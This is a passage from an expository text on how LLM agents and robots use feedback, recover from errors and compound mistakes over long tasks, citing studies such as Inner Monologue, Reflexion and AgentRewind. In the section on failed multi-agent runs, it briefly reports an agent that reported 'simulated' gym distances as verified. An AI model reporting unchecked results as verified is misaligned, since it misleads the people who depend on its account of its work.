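The order isn't strict. If the robot has picked up the wrong carton, the owner's comment is more useful than any force reading. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how much such comments help by asking models to improve flawed answers. In the more naturalistic of two tests, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without the user's comment and 89% with it. A small model improved from 26% to 53%.

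### Inner Monologue

SayCan listed every skill as completed, whether or not it had worked. In a follow-up, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, put the results into the text that the language model read before choosing the next skill. They tried three kinds of feedback:

- a yes or no on whether the last skill had succeeded
- a description of the scene, usually a list of visible objects
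- a person's answers to questions that the model asked

In one test, a real robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks and sort food from condiments, in separate tasks. The researchers added random errors to its movements, typically 4 mm, so that some grasps would fail. With only a list of objects from the start of the task, the robot succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after each step raised this to 45%, while instead reporting whether each step had succeeded raised it to 40%. With both, the robot succeeded in 90% of runs. The updated list included objects that other objects had hidden at the start, and the reports let the model retry failed grasps. Each version had only ten runs per task, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

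They also compared their system with SayCan in 120 trials in an office kitchen. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Their system completed 48.7% when it received success reports and 60.4% when it also received object lists. The difference was largest when people deliberately made skills fail. SayCan then completed 12.5% of one group of tasks and none of the other two, while their system with both kinds of feedback completed 33% to 75% of each group.

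People supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so this test measured how much good feedback helps, not whether a robot could produce it. The success detector also made mistakes, so the robot sometimes wasted time repeating an action that had already succeeded, or the model continued as if a failed action had worked. Sometimes the model ignored the feedback and proposed skills involving objects that weren't there.

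The content of a feedback message could also change the plan. When the robot failed to lift a purple block, trying again would have been reasonable if the model had been told only that the attempt failed. Huang and colleagues added the hint that the block was too heavy, and the model proposed finding a lighter one.

### "Nothing happens"

ALFWorld, the text game that Yao and colleagues used to test ReAct, often gives much poorer feedback. If the agent types a command that can't work, the game prints "Nothing happens." The message is the same whether the agent is in the wrong place, has empty hands or is facing a closed drawer.

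*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a log that shows the effect of weak or ignored feedback. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug and the lamp on desk 1 and picked up the mug. Then it decided to look for a lamp and typed "go to desk 1", although it was already there, and nothing happened. It went to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and tried twice to use it. Nothing happened either time, and the attempt failed.

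Yuan, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *RPMS*, describe a cycle in which an agent that is wrong about where it is or what it holds tries impossible actions. The feedback doesn't reveal which belief is wrong, so the agent can draw another false conclusion and choose an even less suitable action. They call the growing gap between the agent's beliefs and the facts *state drift*.

One remedy keeps part of the agent's memory outside the language model. Ordinary code reads each reply and updates a record of the agent's location, what it is holding, which containers are open, and where it last saw each object. The prompt also includes a manual of rules, such as the rule that the agent must be at the microwave and holding an object to heat it. Lessons from earlier games enter the prompt only if they fit the current situation. For example, a lesson that begins with an empty hand is left out when the agent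 is carrying a mug.

| Model | ReAct alone | With the record, rules and lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 98.5% |

Each model had one attempt at each of 134 games. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of failures fell from 18 to 2. With the smallest model, the rules alone produced 14.9 of the 23.9 points of improvement, while lessons without rules worsened performance on some kinds of task.

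The game's replies were no more informative than before, so the agents had been failing partly because they lost track of facts they had already seen, such as the lamp in the description of desk 1. But the remedy depends on rules that fit a small, fixed game, and nobody can list every reason why a real refrigerator door won't open. Improving the feedback message would often be easier. A skill that returns "the gripper closed fully with nothing between the fingers" gives the model much more information than one that returns "failed".

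### A gripper reading that repeated the command

Misleading feedback is harder to notice than an uninformative message. In RoboDojo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra received a number for each gripper's opening, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). In the default interface, that number was the opening the model had requested, not the one the fingers had reached.

In *JustRUA*, Wang and colleagues give an example from a task with test tubes. The model told the gripper to close to 0.24, and the interface reported 0.24, but the fingers had stopped at 0.44, or 13.6 mm apart, and each was pressing on the tube with about 25 newtons. The robot was holding the tube, but the model couldn't tell this from the reported value, which would have been 0.24 with or without a tube. The model could even have concluded that the tube had slipped out, because fingers closed to 0.24 would have left no room for it.

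When the researchers supplied the measured opening and forces, the number of times a gripper closed on nothing fell slightly, from 47 to 41 over 42 episodes. The same readings in a longer technical format, which took up about 3,100 characters per decision instead of 1,800, left the number at 47. The longer format also filled the context so quickly that the harness had to shorten the record in many episodes.

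The model could also treat its own commands as results. In a xylophone task, it counted key presses that had never registered. An AI agent that reviewed the practice runs then revised its written guide to separate attempted presses from confirmed ones. SayCan also added steps to its list of completed steps without confirming that they had succeeded.

### The mug beside its peg

A model can misread a camera image. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a task in which Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. In the head camera's image, a mug's handle overlapped a peg, and Astra took this as evidence that the mug was hanging there. It didn't check whether the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table.

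Overlap between the handle and the peg in an image is weak evidence that the mug is hanging on the peg, because a single image doesn't record distance directly. An object x to the side of the camera's line of sight and z in front of the camera appears at a position proportional to x/z. A handle 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away appears at 0.10, and so does a peg 12 cm to the side and 120 cm away, so they overlap even though the peg is 20 cm further back. A second camera 30 cm to the right, facing the same way, would show the handle at −0.20 and the peg at −0.15, so they would appear apart. The robot could also loosen its grip slightly and see whether the mug starts to fall.

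A signal that the task is unfinished may not help an agent correct its mistake. In a jigsaw task, Astra reported that all four pieces formed the required rectangle, but noted that the episode hadn't ended. It could infer that something was still wrong, but not which gap was too wide. It kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart.

Sometimes the robot can get better feedback by moving a camera. In a test on real robots, Astra had to put a flower in a vase. On a one-armed robot, the wrist camera had no view of the vase's mouth while the gripper held the flower above it, and the flower fell beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera faced the vase's mouth, then put the flower in.

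### Evidence that nobody acted on

Good evidence can reach an agent and have no effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026; not the *JustRUA* team) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each run, it looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, and for anything recorded before the failure that contradicted that error.

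Such contradicting evidence appeared in 68 runs, or 72%. Agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. The runs where agents didn't mention the evidence or carried on despite it make up 88% of the 68.

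In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent, tool or checker flagged a problem. The agents usually responded by trying again or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the original error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had made the agents repeat themselves, so the repetition came back in a different form.

The 88% comes from a sample of failed runs, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence overall. An agent that notices a contradiction and recovers may finish its task, which would keep that run out of the sample. A language model, Claude, also did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues had no human annotations to compare with its own. They partly checked its work on 88 runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake. In 59% of those runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake, though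 the two need not coincide. The runs also come from older systems, such as Magentic-One, so newer agents may do better.

A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, found another problem. In 25 of 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who read only that answer would have blamed an agent for it.

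Agents may repeat mistakes partly because language models tend to continue patterns in their context, and a failed request becomes part of the pattern. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a test of six small models using tools, reports that all six became more likely to repeat a failed request once the request and its error message were in the context. In 19% of cases, the model's preferred next request was an exact copy of the failed one, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the request itself, whatever the error message was. Larger models may resist this better. A harness can also count repeated failures and block another identical attempt, much as Shakey's builders considered doing.

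Early plans are particularly hard to change. In *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted wrong directions in agents' plans and found that the first round of feedback corrected 46% of them, but the next two rounds corrected only 13% and 7% of those that remained. At those rates, about 44 of every 100 would remain after all three rounds. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a similar tendency in ordinary tasks, in which agents settle on one interpretation early and follow it for the rest of the run.

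*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) recommends that, when the setting is unfamiliar and the stakes are high, agents carry out only a short part of a plan before looking again. But looking more often won't help an agent that interprets every new photograph in the light of its old plan. A separate checker that sees the original request and the latest evidence may be more likely to notice the mistake. In the study of failed runs, Claude judged that an independent checker could have caught the error in 74% of them, although nobody reran the tasks with a checker to test this.

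### Can a model correct itself?

*Reflexion* puts a second loop around the agent's usual one:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt.
3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the record and writes a note about what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The harness adds the note to the agent's context, resets the task and starts again.

In ALFWorld, the evaluator was a simple rule that ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same reply, or took more than 30 actions. Over repeated attempts, with up to three notes in its context, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games. Without the notes, it stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

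The note about the desk lamp was only partly right. According to the note, the agent's mistake was looking for the mug before the lamp, but the real mistake was leaving the desk that had both. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location on desk 1, which the agent had observed. On the next attempt, the agent finished in three actions. The game also put everything back in place between attempts, which wouldn't happen in a real kitchen.

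An experiment with 50 hard programming problems measured the effect of writing notes separately from the effect of checking the work. GPT-4 wrote its own tests and ran its programs on them.

| What the model could do | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Write one program | 60% |
| Write notes, but not run tests | 52% |
| Run tests, but not write notes | 60% |
| Run tests and write notes | 68% |

Notes alone made the results worse because, without tests, the model couldn't detect when a program was already correct and kept changing it. When the model had tests but no notes, the tests revealed errors, but its changes didn't fix them.

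The quality of the tests mattered too. On one set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and *Reflexion* raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On another set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The method also failed to help agents find products in an online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four attempts because the notes weren't useful.

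In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their own answers and answer again, without any outside information. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8% after two reviews. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer to a maths problem, it was more likely to spoil a correct one than to fix a wrong one.

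Several earlier studies, including *Reflexion* on questions that required reasoning, had found improvements from self-correction. Huang and colleagues pointed out that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. With this guidance, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions within two reviews. Each question has five options, so guessing at random among the remaining ones, up to twice for each wrong answer, would have raised the score from 75.8% to 87.9%. Most of the apparent self-correction could therefore have come from the model being told that its answer was wrong and trying again.

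Feedback from another copy of the same model didn't help much either. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated maths problems, producing nine answers in total for each, they solved 83.0% of them. Taking the most common of nine separate answers solved 88.2%.

Those models are long out of date, and developers now train models to check their reasoning before they answer. In the *SIMMER* cooking tests, the stronger models improved their plans by reviewing them, but they used a checklist that people had written. *AhaPro* (2026) notes that training through trial and error can improve self-correction, and that models correct their reasoning better when shown where the error is. But a model can find a better answer and still not adopt it.

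Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers in *The Horizon Gap* and still describe self-correction without outside evidence as unreliable. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), another review, cites results in which such self-correction lowered scores on harder tests. Outside feedback doesn't fully solve the problem. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models, including Claude 3.7, often failed to make full use of it. The researchers ruled out several explanations, such as the models' confidence in their first answers, but couldn't find the cause, and their remedies brought only modest gains.

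For a robot, the type of error matters more than the age of the model. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a stronger model can find its mistake by thinking longer. The photograph of the flower didn't show the mouth of the vase, so more thinking could at best have led the model to move the camera.

Chen and colleagues also found that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If a 50-step task fails, any of the 50 steps could be responsible. Researchers therefore increasingly give agents feedback on each step, but a step can succeed and still be a mistake. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts an object into a compartment and later finds that this compartment was the only one that could hold a larger object. A success detector would have correctly reported that the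 first object was in place.

Hong and colleagues' system therefore judges its actions more than once. It scores several possible actions before choosing one, assesses the result, and reconsiders earlier choices at milestones such as leaving a room. It then uses those later judgements to adjust the model's parameters during the task, whereas *Reflexion* only adds notes to the context. They report large gains on two sets of simulated tasks. But a language model makes the judgements, so if it misreads a photograph, the system can train itself on the mistake.

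## When do small errors ruin a long task, and when does recovery save it?

Suppose the milk robot's plan has seven steps and each step works 95% of the time. If a single failure ruins the task, the robot succeeds in about 70% of its attempts (0.95⁷). If the robot detects every failure and can safely retry the step once, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The robot then succeeds in about 98% of its attempts (0.9975⁷), even though its arm is no more skilful.

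### One chance in a hundred, a hundred times

If a task has N necessary steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, the chance that all of them succeed is pᴺ. For p = 0.99, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps and is 37% at 100.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula against language models in March 2023, on a debate slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, each based on the ones before it. If each token has a chance e of making the answer irreversibly wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, 37% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, and longer answers would be correct less often.

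The algebra is right, but it depends on the assumptions that the chance of an error is constant and independent of earlier errors, and that the model never corrects an error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states both assumptions when it uses the same formula.

Errors are often not independent. Suppose a robot never fails in 90% of kitchens, but in the other 10%, where the light is bad, each step fails one time in ten. Averaged over all kitchens, a step succeeds 99% of the time. The robot completes a 69-step task in about 90% of kitchens, compared with 50% if errors were independent. Dependence can also make things worse, if one error makes the next more likely.

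Agents can often correct their errors. A language model that has written a wrong sum can't delete it, but it can write that the sum is wrong and work it out again. A robot that has put a carton on the wrong shelf can move it.

The formula can also support optimism about language models. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of success falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. For s = 0.5, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that a gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can let a model finish tasks ten times as long.

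### Clean, contaminated or failed

Wang and colleagues, who found that agents mostly ignored the evidence of their errors in 95 failed runs, also describe a simple model that allows for recovery. At any step, a run is in one of three states:

- *Clean*: there is no uncorrected error. At each step, the run becomes contaminated with probability q.
- *Contaminated*: there is an error, but the agent could still repair it. At each step, the agent repairs it with probability r, or it causes failure with probability b.
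- *Failed*: no later action can save the task.

Once the milk robot has put a jar on the edge of the shelf, the run is contaminated. The run has failed if the jar falls and breaks, assuming the owner wanted it intact.

With q = 3% and b = 5%, the results over 100 steps are:

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Errors that eventually cause failure | Runs that haven't failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
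| 0 | 100% | 11% |
| 5% | 50% | 31% |
| 25% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 9% | 77% |

The differences in the last column come from the middle column, because the agent makes mistakes at the same rate in all four rows. A contaminated run ends in either repair or failure, so the share of errors that cause failure is b/(r + b).

Preventing errors can improve long-run survival in this model just as much as recovering from them, although Wang and colleagues conclude that survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. Starting from the second row, doubling the chance of repair to 10% raises survival from 31% to 44%, while halving the error rate to 1.5% raises it to 53%. The risk per step is roughly q × b/(r + b), so halving the error rate q always halves the risk. Doubling the chance of repair r comes close to halving it only when repair is already much more likely than failure.

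Recovery also helps less when errors quickly become permanent. If r stays at 50% but b rises from 5% to 50%, survival falls from 77% to 23%. The agent is as good at repairing errors as before, but half of them now cause failure before it can fix them.

These probabilities are illustrative, and the model keeps them constant throughout a run. In practice, an agent's first error can make a second more likely.

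### Why one error can lead to another

Many robots learn by imitating recordings of human operators. A good operator rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. If the robot's gripper drifts 2 cm to the side, its camera shows a scene unlike most in the recordings. Its next movement is therefore less reliable and may take it further off course.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how badly errors can compound when a learner imitates an expert. Let ε be the learner's chance of a mistake per step in situations the expert's behaviour leads to, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the learner's first mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations where it gets every remaining step wrong, so a first mistake at step t leads to T − t + 1 wrong steps, counting the first. If ε is the same at every step, summing ε(T − t + 1) over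 the task gives an average of at most εT(T + 1)/2 wrong steps. Ross and Bagnell's bound is εT², about twice as large, because it also covers learners whose mistakes come mostly at the start.

For ε = 0.1%, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and about 500 in a 1,000-step task. A learner that always recovered at once would average 0.1 and 1 wrong steps, respectively. A task that is ten times as long can therefore produce a hundred times as many wrong steps if the learner can't recover, but ten times as many if it can.

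In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train the learner on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner, and repeat from step 2.

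The learner then practises in the situations its own actions create. The total loss from its mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited further loss. If the robot has poured the milk onto the floor, the expert's advice comes too late. DAgger also needs an expert to label many situations, and a real robot has to make the mistakes first.

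Language models, which tend to repeat failed requests in their context, can have a similar problem. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning. The prompt gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Most of the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, so a constant error rate could not explain the result.

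To check whether the longer context alone was confusing the models, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were right, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and making the models larger didn't eliminate it.

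Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training by trial and error may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their old answers.

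Removing old turns from the context also helped models without such reasoning. This works for a running total because only the latest total matters, but a milk robot still needs its old photographs.

Reasoning greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent and never corrected, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one error in 9,750 steps.

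Adding numbers is much simpler than working in a kitchen, and the evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs in the text game ALFWorld and judged by eye that about 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made the next one harder, or difficult tasks may have caused both the first failure and the later ones.

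### Do agents have a half-life?

Another way to study long tasks is to compare an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The research organisation METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a curve for each model,

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β controls how steeply success falls, and h is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the best model's horizon was around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. These are software tasks, so the horizon doesn't show how long a robot could work in a kitchen.

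Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of the curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, its success rate halves with every extra h minutes, where h is the half-life. This is a constant-hazard model, where the *hazard* is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far.

In the model, the horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises above 50%. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50% (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). An agent with a 50-minute horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% and 43 seconds at 99%.

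Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts, as though agents become less likely to fail once they survive the early part of a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord, who changed his mind in 2026, as saying that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

Zhao argues that these data can't support that conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. An agent completes (90 + 30)/2 = 60% of one-hour tasks and (81 + 9)/2 = 45% of two-hour tasks. It looks as though 40% of runs fail in the first hour and only 25% of the rest fail in the second. The hazard within each task is constant, and it only appears to fall because most of the runs that survive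 the first hour are on easy tasks.

Running each task more than once can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task expose the agent to the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. In the example, the agent succeeds on both runs 45% of the time, which matches its success rate on two-hour tasks. If it succeeds on both runs more often than it succeeds on two-hour tasks, the hazard rises during a task, and if less often, the hazard falls.

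Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that measured the horizon for four successes in a row. With a constant hazard, this horizon would be four times shorter than the ordinary one. It was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which in Zhao's model suggests that the hazard rises during a task. Different researchers have interpreted much the same data as showing a constant, falling or rising hazard.

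Even the repeated runs depend on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models. Each experiment doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Accuracy on those shared steps was lower in the longer version every time. Much of this drop came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. An agent can therefore do worse from the start of a long task, before any errors can accumulate.

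A time horizon usefully summarizes how an agent's success varies with task length, but an engineer can't tell from it whether a robot that has worked for an hour without trouble is now more or less likely to fail.

### How often do agents recover?

To study recovery, researchers have to examine what the agent does during each run. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B carry out long tasks with software tools, and used a larger language model to mark each error and judge whether the agent later corrected it.

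| | Both tests together | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 83.7% | 79.4% | 96.0% |
| Steps with an error | 19.5% | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| Errors later repaired | 18.7% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them | 14.2% | 18.0% | 3.4% |

The agent repaired a similar share of its errors in both tests. But it made more errors in τ²-Bench, where it talks to a simulated customer while following a company's rules, so it was far less likely to repair all of them.

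Li and Cai then trained the model to recover. Their software looked for points where similar runs split and some did much worse, or where the agent had repeated a sequence of actions. It returned the run to a saved state near that point, added a hint from a stronger model, and let the agent continue. The training then rewarded the actions that had improved the result, with the hint removed from the text so that the agent would learn to recover without it. In one example after training, the agent set a budget of 20,000 in the wrong currency, noticed that it had ignored the conversion, and changed the budget to 2,857.14 dollars.

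The model's overall score on the two tests rose from 39.6 to 45.4. But the share of errors it repaired was only about 2.5 percentage points higher than with an ordinary training method, and it still left most errors unrepaired. These figures are for a small model, and a language model judged the repairs.

A much stronger model recovered far more often when it had more time. RoboDojo normally limits the number of steps in each attempt at a simulated task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%, when it had ten times as many steps, with demonstrations available under both limits. It completed about three quarters of the attempts it had not finished within the standard limit, and the largest gains were on tasks that required precise movements.

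The simulator didn't reset the scene when the standard limit ran out, so Astra had to continue with its earlier mistakes still in place. If every step had carried a fixed risk of unrecoverable failure, extra steps could not have helped this much. In many of the runs that failed at the standard limit, Astra was still correcting its mistakes when the steps ran out.

More steps improved success only modestly on LHPR-VLN, a test of finding the way through a series of places, and success there remained the lowest of all the tests. An agent could get stuck on the way to one place, lose track of its plan and wander without making progress.

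Successful recovery usually required a different approach rather than a repeat of the same movement. In a glasses-folding task, Astra switched to gripping the glasses from the side, tested the grip with a small lift and then finished the task, though only after the standard limit had passed.

A correction can also undo earlier work, so an agent that keeps looking for improvements needs to know when to stop. In another task, Astra had already put away a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on a stand. It went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off the stand and ran out of steps before it could hang them up again.

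The extra steps also took a lot of time. An attempt at a RoboDojo task with the higher limit lasted more than three hours on average, and many of the most expensive attempts still failed. On a physical robot, each retry risks spills, falls or damage to the machine.

### When does voting help?

An agent can try to avoid errors, rather than repair them, by asking several copies of a model for the next step and taking the most common answer. If each of three copies is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Over 100 steps, the chance of making no errors rises from 37% with one copy to 97% with three.

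But the copies may make the same mistakes. Suppose all three copies make half of their errors together. The majority is then wrong on about 0.5% of steps, and the chance of completing 100 steps is only about 60%. Adding more copies would barely help, because nearly all the remaining errors are shared.

Voting can work extremely well on the right task. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Elliot Meyerson and others that completed more than a million steps of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without an error. The system used a fresh model call for each move, threw out suspicious answers, and chose among the rest by vote. The rules were fixed, the strategy was known, and each call received the exact position of every disc.

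Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped much less on their running-total task. They had a model answer many times in parallel without written reasoning, using as many tokens in total as one answer with reasoning. The majority vote was only slightly better than a single answer without reasoning, and far less reliable than the answer with reasoning. If a calculation is too hard for the model to do in one go, voting among its answers can't fix that.

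For a robot, the copies also share any sensor errors. When Astra mistook a mug in front of a peg for a mug hanging on it, three copies looking at the same image might well have made the same mistake, so a second camera would be more useful than another vote. Wang and colleagues cite a study of software that approves payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the checkers depended on a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of votes was just as safe but blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule.

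A second check helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two checks each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. But if the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, they miss 5%. An engineer therefore needs to test the second check on errors the first one missed, since its overall accuracy can be misleading.

### When does a checkpoint help?

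A *checkpoint* is a saved state that an agent can return to. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. If the agent checks for errors only at the end and starts again whenever it finds one, it will need about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it checks its work every 10 steps and saves a checkpoint when all 10 are correct, it repeats only those 10 after an error, and the task takes about 1,106 steps on average.

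This calculation assumes that the check finds every error. If it misses one faulty group of steps in ten, the agent will sometimes save a mistake and build on it. The chance that the result contains no errors after just 100 steps is then about 90%.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints on 82 long engineering tasks for software agents. The system saved the agent's context and working files before every decision. If the agent judged that it was stuck, it chose an earlier checkpoint and wrote a note about what it had learned. The system then restored the context and files from that checkpoint and added the note to the context.

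GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on from its current position, and 87.8% when it could go back. Removing parts of the system lowered the second figure:

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on only | 62.2% |
| Go back, with everything restored and a note | 87.8% |
| Go back without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Go back without a note | 51.2% |
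| Go back without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Going back without restoring the files was worse than never going back. The agent's context then described an earlier version of the files, much as Shakey's model was out of date after someone had moved a box. Without a note about its mistake, the agent risked repeating it.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and list a set of image files, including six that were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. With the wrong setting, the listing program overwrote the damaged files with working ones. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed to meet all the requirements in 26 restarts. The agent with checkpoints went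 back to just before it ran the listing program, kept its repairs and finished the task.

The agents in this test had unusually good feedback. Whenever they submitted their work, the software showed them the first requirement they hadn't met. An agent without such a check might not notice that it needed to go back, or might go back to a checkpoint that already contained the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 of the other 60, the fault was in the plan, the description of the task or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it.

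Returning to a checkpoint also doesn't always undo everything the agent has done. Zhuang and colleagues' system could restore files in the agent's workspace, but it couldn't take back a message or reverse an order with an outside company. Going back can even make things worse if the agent no longer has a record of a payment and makes it again. In one test that Wang and colleagues cite, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each request had a unique label that let the receiving service recognise repeats.

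A simulator can save the position of every object in a kitchen and restore it exactly. In a real kitchen, the milk robot can restore its context and return its arm to an earlier position. It would still have to put the carton, jars and door back itself, with the same arm and camera it was using when it made the mistake.

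## What changes when an agent's mistakes are physical?

The milk robot can put the carton, jars and door back only if nothing has spilled or broken. A coding agent can usually return to a saved copy and easily try again, and version-control software lists every line that changed, including accidental changes. When the milk robot tries again, it wears its motors and may break something, and no software lists everything its elbow touched on the way to the shelf.

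A robot also makes so many movements that even rare mistakes add up. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

### Eight robots and an emergency stop

In simulation, GPT-6 Astra could study recordings of successful attempts and take ten times the usual number of steps. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes trials on eight real robots, where Astra had neither advantage. The robots were three single arms, a pair of arms, a two-armed robot with human-like hands, two wheeled robots and a humanoid. Astra received camera images, information about each robot and, in some cases, written advice from a person. The usual limit was one hour of real time instead of a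 number of steps.

An operator held an emergency stop throughout, and a person judged the physical result. On one arm, the operator also approved each movement before the robot made it. The humanoid wore a loose safety strap when it walked.

| Task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Navigation and search | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug into a socket | 0 of 11 |

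The first result matches what Astra achieved in simulation. The pair of arms did better, succeeding in all 14 attempts at tasks such as stacking paper cups and folding a T-shirt. But the team presented these attempts as demonstrations of what Astra can do, so they don't show how often it would fail.

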